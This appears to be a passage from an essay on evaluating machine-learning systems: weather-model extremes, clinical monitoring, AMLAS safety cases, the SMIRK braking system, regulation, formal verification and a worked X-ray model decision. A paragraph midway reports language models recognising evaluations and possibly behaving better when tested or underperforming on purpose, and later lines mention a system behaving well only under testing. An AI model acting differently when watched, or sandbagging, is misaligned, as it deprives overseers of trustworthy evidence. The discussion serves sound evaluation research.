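In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) dispute the comparison for another reason. The three learned models give a single forecast and were trained to minimise squared error, so they predict the average of the possible outcomes. If temperatures of 36 and 42 degrees are equally likely, the forecast that minimises squared error is 39, which can't match a record of 42. HRES simulates one possible course of the weather, which can reach the extreme. They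 argue that it would be fairer to compare systems that give a range of forecasts.

They made this comparison for heat in 2022. Depending on the forecast length, 39% to 45% of records were hotter than every one of the physics-based system's 50 forecasts. For WeatherNext 2, a learned model with 64 forecasts, the share was 9% to 17%. For forecasts three days ahead, its Brier score for records was 24% better than the physics-based system's. A statistical correction to the physics-based forecasts closed the gap in missed records but improved their Brier score by only 14%.

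The result also depended on the reference data. Wessel and colleagues had used the European centre's own starting conditions, on which WeatherNext 2 had received its final training, as the accepted answers. These conditions contained 795,818 heat records and ERA5 contained 622,799, but only 317,268 appeared in both. Against ERA5, the learned models no longer clearly outperformed the physics-based system, and they did worse at some forecast lengths. Against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, the learned models again did better, WeatherNext 2 by 10% to 19%.

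The two studies suggest that a learned model needn't be worse on record heat if it forecasts a range of outcomes. Zhang and colleagues had expected such models to have similar trouble with records because they are trained on the same history. These models may still have trouble with record cold and wind, which Wessel and colleagues did not test. Their results also cover only one year. A record in one place may also resemble weather elsewhere in a model's training data. According to Zhang and colleagues, GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented rainfall of 2024 well, possibly for this reason. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (2026) uses "gray swan" for an extreme event that is physically possible but absent from the historical record. Because historical reference data contain no gray swans, testers can only approximate them, for example by removing known extremes from the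 training data and testing the model on those.

### When the test itself differs from use

A test can differ from use even if the patients are the same. Records collected afterwards may include notes that staff entered hours late, and a retrospective test can't show whether staff will be too busy to answer alerts. Testers can discover such differences with a silent trial, in which the model runs on live data at the clinic but nobody sees its output. They learn whether the images arrive in the right format and how often the model fails to return a result, and the model can't influence the outcomes they measure it against.

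Some language models show signs of recognising that they are being evaluated, for instance by mentioning it in their reasoning. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that such signs became more common during one experimental training run. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the results don't show how it behaves in ordinary use. Adding more test cases of the same kind doesn't help, because they share the feature that lets the model recognise the test. Testers can make the cases more realistic or draw them from real use, but a model that doesn't mention a test may still have recognised it. A good result is therefore weaker evidence of how the model will behave in use, especially for behaviour it could easily adjust, such as following rules. The problem matters less for tests of ability, unless the model has a reason to underperform.

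### Monitoring after release

In 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked the public how to measure the performance of AI medical devices in use. FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) notes that makers evaluate many such devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which are "not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments". The FDA asked for methods already working at scale, including what should trigger a closer look and how to combine automatic monitoring with expert review. Yoo and Bailey (2025), in *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*, note that the request followed draft guidance from early 2025 that urged makers to plan monitoring before release. The request set no rules, and the FDA promised only to consider the comments, which were due by December 1, 2025.

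The easiest form of monitoring is a drift alarm, which goes off when the inputs or outputs move outside their usual range. Suppose the invented X-ray model reads 1,000 images a month. If nothing has changed, it should flag about 183 of them, with a standard deviation of about 12, so the makers could set the alarm to go off at fewer than 146 flags or more than 220. A fall in prevalence to 2% would reduce the flags to about 117 and trigger the alarm. But if the model's sensitivity fell from 93% to 83%, it would flag only about 10 fewer patients a month, which is too small a change to trigger the alarm.

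To notice the lost sensitivity, the clinics need fresh accepted answers for unflagged patients as well as flagged ones. Testing a random tenth of the unflagged patients, as suggested earlier for the reference set, would add about 80 laboratory tests a month. Over a year, the clinics would expect to find about 8 missed cases if nothing had changed, and about 20 if sensitivity had fallen to 83%. This monitoring works, but it may take most of a year to give a clear answer. Clinics can get one sooner by testing a larger share of patients or by pooling their results.

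Setting more alarms also produces more false ones. If the makers track 20 independent quantities every day and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, they will get about one false alarm a day and may soon stop investigating alarms.

When monitoring shows a problem, the makers may be able to correct it by local recalibration, in which they fit a correction such as Platt scaling to recent cases from the clinic and check it on later ones. This can work well for a model like EuroSCORE, which still ranked patients about as well as before but gave risks that were too high. A model that no longer separates the sick from the healthy has to be retrained and tested again, because recalibration leaves the ranking unchanged.

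### When the model's advice changes the outcome

Monitoring becomes much harder if people act on the predictions. Suppose a hospital model gives each of 100 patients a 40% risk of sepsis. Doctors treat all of them early, and only 20 develop it. The model now appears to overestimate the risk, although 40 would have become ill without the treatment. If the hospital recalibrates the model to predict a 20% risk, doctors may stop treating similar patients early, and 40 in every 100 will develop sepsis. Van Calster and colleagues call this a particularly difficult topic, because nobody observes what would have happened without the intervention.

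A model's advice can also make it look better than it is. Wong, Currey and colleagues counted patients as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and given antibiotics, among other criteria. An alert may prompt a doctor to order both, which makes the patient more likely to meet the definition and the alert more likely to count as correct. The researchers think this effect was probably small, because they found no significant change in sepsis rates after the hospitals adopted the new version, and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old one. They would have preferred to run both versions without showing doctors the alerts, but the hospitals relied on the alerts for patient care.

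A hospital can reduce the problem by recording which patients received treatment because of an alert, and by introducing the model in some wards before others, so that it can compare patients in wards with and without the model. It could also withhold a random share of alerts, but this is hard to justify once doctors believe that the alerts save lives. The X-ray model is easier to monitor in this respect because its flag can't change whether a patient has tuberculosis on the day of the X-ray, though it does determine who gets the laboratory test.

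## Deciding whether the results justify use

The makers of the invented X-ray model now have scores, intervals, a reliability diagram and results for separate groups, but somebody still has to decide whether clinics may use it. That decision requires an argument from the results to a claim about future patients. Suppose the claim is that the model finds at least 90% of the tuberculosis among coughing patients at these clinics, and the evidence is that it flagged 186 of 200 diseased X-rays. The evidence supports the claim only if the accepted answers are right, the 200 X-rays are a fair sample of the clinics' patients, nobody used them to build the model, and future patients will resemble past ones. An assessor who doubts any of these assumptions should doubt the claim, however good the score is.

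Like car makers, engineers in nuclear power, rail and aviation write such arguments up as safety cases. In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) draw the argument as a diagram with the main claim at the top, supporting claims below it and evidence at the bottom. They put assumptions in separate boxes so that an assessor can find and challenge them.

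### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS is the University of York's method for building a safety case for one learned component. Paterson and colleagues illustrate it with a model that finds stop signs for a driverless car.

1. The engineers describe the component's job and surroundings, and work out which of the car's safety requirements apply to it. The model must detect a stop sign in 95% of the video frames in which one is within 80 metres, report a sign that isn't there in fewer than 1% of frames, and place each sign to within 1.2 metres.
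2. They translate these requirements into measures that suit machine learning. Here the mean average precision, which combines detection and position, must be at least 0.90, including in specified levels of rain, fog and glare.
3. They write requirements for the data and collect three sets. The development data are for building the model, the internal test data for judging finished candidates, and the verification data for the final test.
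4. The developers train candidates, choose one, and record the reason for each decision in a log.
5. Testers check the chosen model on the verification data, independently of its development. They may also try to prove some properties formally.
6. The engineers install the model in the car, test it again and plan how to monitor it. The car's computer may need a compressed version of the model, which can be less accurate, so they repeat the verification tests on that computer.

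Each stage produces part of the argument, and a failure can send the engineers back to an earlier stage. The translation in the second stage needs its own justification, because a combined score of 0.90 could conceal a failure on one of the three original requirements. Paterson and colleagues want the engineers to show that the score conceals no such failure.

AMLAS requires data to be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate, much as Picard and colleagues do. For instance, if the pictures come from Germany, somebody has to remove those with signs that British roads don't have. The verification data, however, need not be balanced or complete, and should contain more than the usual share of realistic but difficult cases, such as a half-hidden sign in fog at dusk. Because these cases are hand-picked, the score on such a set does not estimate the error rate in ordinary use.

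AMLAS does not supply the figures, and Paterson and colleagues list precise safety metrics and the justification of data requirements among the open questions. The method was designed mainly for supervised learning (learning from labelled examples), not for large language models. It covers only the learned component, so engineers have to combine it with an analysis of the whole system. When researchers applied AMLAS to a system that helps diagnose prostate cancer, clinical use revealed a hazard that the designers had missed. The system could correctly report cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue on its map, an error that would not lower a score based only on the diagnosis.

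### A published safety case

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) uses AMLAS to present a complete safety case for SMIRK, an emergency-braking system that runs in a driving simulator. When the radar detects an object that the car would hit in less than four seconds, a neural network looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. A "safety cage" then rejects images that look too unlike the training data. SMIRK brakes if the image passes this check and the network has detected a pedestrian with enough confidence.

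The engineers identified two hazards. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, which could be fatal, although the driver can still brake. Or it might brake for something other than a pedestrian, which they call ghost braking. This can also be fatal, and the driver has no chance to prevent it. The engineers limited operation to a single-lane country road in clear daylight, at no more than 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who must be upright.

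Engineers who had not helped develop the network led the verification. They used 208,884 images of simulated people and objects that did not appear in the other two sets.

| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
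| Runs of five frames with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

SMIRK's network alone produced too many false detections. With the safety cage, it was within all four limits, and the verifiers concluded that it met every requirement. The cage cut false detections within 80 metres from 330 to 23 but raised misses from 210 to 2,972. That trade-off is defensible if drivers can brake for a pedestrian SMIRK misses.

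However, an assessor could also object to the published figures. The written requirement allows two or more misses in only 1% of runs of frames, but the results use a limit of 3%. The system with the cage, at 2.3%, meets the 3% limit but not the written requirement. The figure for correct detections is also hard to interpret because it is a share of all images, including those without a pedestrian, so even a perfect detector would have scored only about 96.3%.

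The results for separate groups raise a more serious doubt. Across all distances, the cage added 2,762 misses, of which 2,546 were images of a construction worker, the only adult man in the verification data, and just 13 were of the woman. Perhaps the worker's clothes looked too different from those of the three people in the development data. Borg and colleagues examine children as the most troublesome group, but the cage reduced detection of the worker far more. The more than 200,000 images showed only three people, so they provide little evidence of how well SMIRK would detect a fourth.

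The engineers then tested the whole system in 25 simulated scenarios with a pedestrian. They chose these from 2,430 combinations of settings so that every pair of settings, such as a child and a fast car, occurred at least once. SMIRK braked in all 25 but hit the pedestrian in two. In one, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car moving at 16 metres per second, and braking hardly slowed the car before the collision. Both scenarios counted as passes because the requirement was to start braking when a collision is imminent, so a pass does not mean that SMIRK avoids a collision.

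Borg and colleagues state that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle. The simulator's scenes contain almost nothing except what the engineers put there, so the network had few opportunities to mistake other things for people. The companies were also so worried about liability that the project largely removed the record of which partner had done what. An assessor deciding whether to approve a real system would want to know who is responsible for each piece of evidence.

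### What official bodies ask for

Regulators mostly tell makers how to justify a pass mark instead of setting one. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, issued as a draft for comment on January 7, 2025, sets out what makers of medical devices should submit. Applicants should check whether a final version has replaced it. Even a final version would only make recommendations, and makers could use another approach that satisfies the law.

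The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) described its approach to machine learning in a 2024 concept paper and published formal proposals for comment in November 2025. For cars, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800, on safety and artificial intelligence, in December 2024.

The EU AI Act is binding law. Article 10 covers the data for high-risk systems, and Article 15 covers their accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws.

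The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published two drafts of voluntary guidance. The first, AI 800-2, covers automated tests of language models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces this draft and acknowledges that such tests "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives". The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) has a similarly limited scope. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) introduces the second draft, AI 200-2, a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organisation's own objectives. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts this method with one-size-fits-all tests. The comment period for AI 200-2 ended on October 6, 2026.

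| Document | Evidence beyond a test score | Who sets the pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| FDA draft guidance | Risk assessment, data management, results for demographic groups, usability and monitoring | The maker proposes it, and the agency judges each application according to risk. |
| EASA proposals | Defined operating conditions, data requirements, robustness, and limits on how far performance may drop on new data | The applicant derives it from safety targets for the aircraft. |
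| ISO/PAS 8800 | Requirements traced to hazards, control of the data, a safety argument and monitoring | The maker derives it from the vehicle's safety requirements. |
| EU AI Act, Articles 10 and 15 | Relevant and representative data, checks for bias, robustness and cybersecurity | The maker must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and declare it in the instructions. |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Stated objectives, test settings, uncertainty and qualified claims | The organisation decides. |
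| NIST AI 200-2 | An assessment of real-world effects designed for the organisation's goals | The organisation decides. |

None of these documents gives a figure such as 90% sensitivity. This is reasonable, because a model that orders a queue of X-rays needs a different figure from one that decides who gets a laboratory test. But a buyer can therefore learn little from compliance about how well a model works. Article 9 of the AI Act does require makers to test against measures and thresholds they defined beforehand, which at least stops them from choosing a pass mark to suit the result.

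Regulators can also judge a model by comparing it with an existing device. The FDA may clear a device with AI as substantially equivalent to one without it if, among other conditions, both have the same intended use and the new device raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness. With this approach, no one has to choose an absolute performance threshold, but the value of the comparison depends on how good the older device is.

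Aviation comes closest to a fixed threshold. For large aircraft, a failure that would be catastrophic must have a probability below about one in a billion per flight hour, while less serious failures may be more frequent. Because tests alone cannot demonstrate a rate this low, applicants have to design the aircraft so that no single learned component needs to achieve it. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft*, by Princeton researchers, recommends that tests of AI link required reliability to the consequences of failure, as aviation does. It also recommends that reports describe the worst failures, since an assistant that rarely fails but deletes a company's database when it does may be less acceptable than one that fails more often but harmlessly.

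### Making up for the missing specification

The simplest remedy is to approve the model for a narrower use. Testers then have fewer conditions to cover and can more easily collect enough cases for each. But somebody must enforce the limits. Restricting SMIRK to clear daylight would do little good in a car that could not detect nightfall. The X-ray model's makers can enforce its limits more easily if each image file records the type of machine, because a few lines of ordinary code can then reject images from unapproved machines.

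That code would be a simple monitor with its own specification. Part of SMIRK's safety cage is a monitor of this kind, with fixed rules such as that pedestrians do not fly. The other part is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. If the rebuilt image differs too much from the original, the cage rejects the original as unfamiliar. The autoencoder is itself a learned model without a specification, so it needs the same kind of testing as the network it monitors. It was so unreliable at close range that the engineers switched it off for objects less than 10 metres away, and it is probably also why the system missed the construction worker. Fixed rules are easier to trust, but they help only with errors that somebody can describe, and no simple rule can recognise an X-ray on which the model has overlooked tuberculosis.

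Human review helps if people see the cases that the model gets wrong and can recognise the error in time. Under the X-ray model's intended use, the laboratory test corrects false alarms, but nobody rechecks unflagged patients, so the review finds none of the missed cases. A radiologist could also read the unflagged X-rays and would find some of the missed cases, though probably not those in which the disease barely shows.

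A staged release lets makers gather evidence while few people are exposed to the model's errors. They might begin with a silent trial, continue with a few clinics that still test patients as before, and only then let the flag affect who is tested. They should decide beforehand which results would stop the release, just as they fix acceptance criteria before a test. Staging does little to reveal very rare failures, which may not appear until thousands of clinics use the model.

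### Proving the properties that can be written down

Engineers can sometimes prove part of what a learned model does. The best-known example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers had computed a huge table listing the advice for each situation, and researchers trained 45 small neural networks to replace it. Each network takes five numbers describing the distance, directions and speeds of two aircraft, and scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

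Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, wrote down properties that the advice should have. One was that if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance and speed, the network must not advise "clear of conflict". In general, such a property has the form

for every input *x* in a region *X*, the output *f*(*x*) satisfies a condition *C*.

The program Reluplex searches *X* for an input that breaks the condition. Each of the network's 300 hidden units calculates a weighted sum and outputs that sum, or zero if the sum is negative. Once the program fixes which units output zero, the network reduces to linear equations, and a standard method can determine whether any input breaks the condition. There are 2³⁰⁰ possible patterns, too many to check one by one, so Reluplex rules out large groups of them together. If it covers every pattern without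 finding a violating input, it has proved the property for all inputs in the region, including untested ones. Katz and colleagues proved several properties this way and found a counterexample to another.

The method suits ACAS Xu because its inputs are physical quantities, so engineers can define "straight ahead" exactly, but they cannot define a pedestrian or a diseased lung in pixels. For image models, they usually prove only that small changes to a particular picture do not change the output. Paterson and colleagues describe such a proof for stop signs in simulated fog, which would cover every fog level up to a limit, but only for the pictures in the verification set. They add that these methods are still too slow for many networks used in industry, and that a mathematically convenient kind of change may have little relevance to safety.

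### Whether guarantees should replace tests

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending formal guarantees to much more powerful AI systems by combining a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and the safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may give an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out.

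Dalrymple and colleagues argue against relying on tests because tests cover only some inputs, while a single failure of a very capable system could be catastrophic. Such a system might also behave well only while people are testing it. A proof would cover situations no tester had thought of, provided the world model includes them. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to help write the models and proofs. People would not have to trust the AI for the proofs, since a simple program can check even a proof that was very hard to find.

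In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson replies that a proof is about a model of the world, not the world itself. He argues that for many of the dangers that worry people most, nobody can build a detailed and accurate enough model. The objection also applies to the X-ray reader. To prove that it finds tuberculosis, its makers would need a mathematical description of how the disease appears on X-rays of all kinds of patients. They don't have one, which is why they trained a model on examples. If they trained another model to supply the description, they would have to test that model on reference data too.

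Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that specifications and world models are difficult to write, and they propose several levels of ambition for each. Their approach is most convincing where the world being modeled is simple and well understood, as with the motion of two aircraft. There, checking the specification and model is much easier than checking the network, so a proof removes a real doubt about the network. For detecting tuberculosis or giving a helpful answer, a proof would mostly replace doubt about the network with doubt about the specification and model, and the makers would still have to rely on tests.

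### The decision on the X-ray model

The calculations made so far support different decisions about different claims.

| Claim | Evidence, with 95% interval | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity is at least 85%. | 1,620 of 1,800, or 90% (88.5% to 91.3%) | The test has shown this. |
| Sensitivity is at least 90%. | 186 of 200, or 93% (88.6% to 95.8%) | The test has not yet shown this. |
| The model works on portable machines. | 6 of 10, or 60% (31% to 83%) | The makers exclude these machines until they have tested them properly. |

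The model's 93% passes the criterion as the makers wrote it, but the criterion should have applied to the lower end of the interval. The clinics cannot tell from a score alone how many future patients the model will miss.

The makers could exclude portable machines. On the remaining machines, the model found 180 of 190 diseased cases, or 94.7%, and the interval starts at 90.6%, just above the requirement. This is a good reason to expect success on those machines, but removing a group after seeing that it did badly tends to raise any model's score. The makers should therefore confirm the result on new X-rays, about 720 of them with disease, as calculated earlier for a true sensitivity of 93%.

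Until then, the clinics can make more limited use of the model. Doctors continue to order laboratory tests as they do now, and also order one for anybody the model flags. The software rejects images from portable machines. The model can then find patients the doctors would have missed, and its misses do no harm as long as nobody treats the absence of a flag as an all-clear. The main drawback is unnecessary tests for healthy patients, and the makers have good evidence about how many there will be at these clinics. If the new X-rays confirm the model's sensitivity, the clinics can begin to test only the patients it flags.
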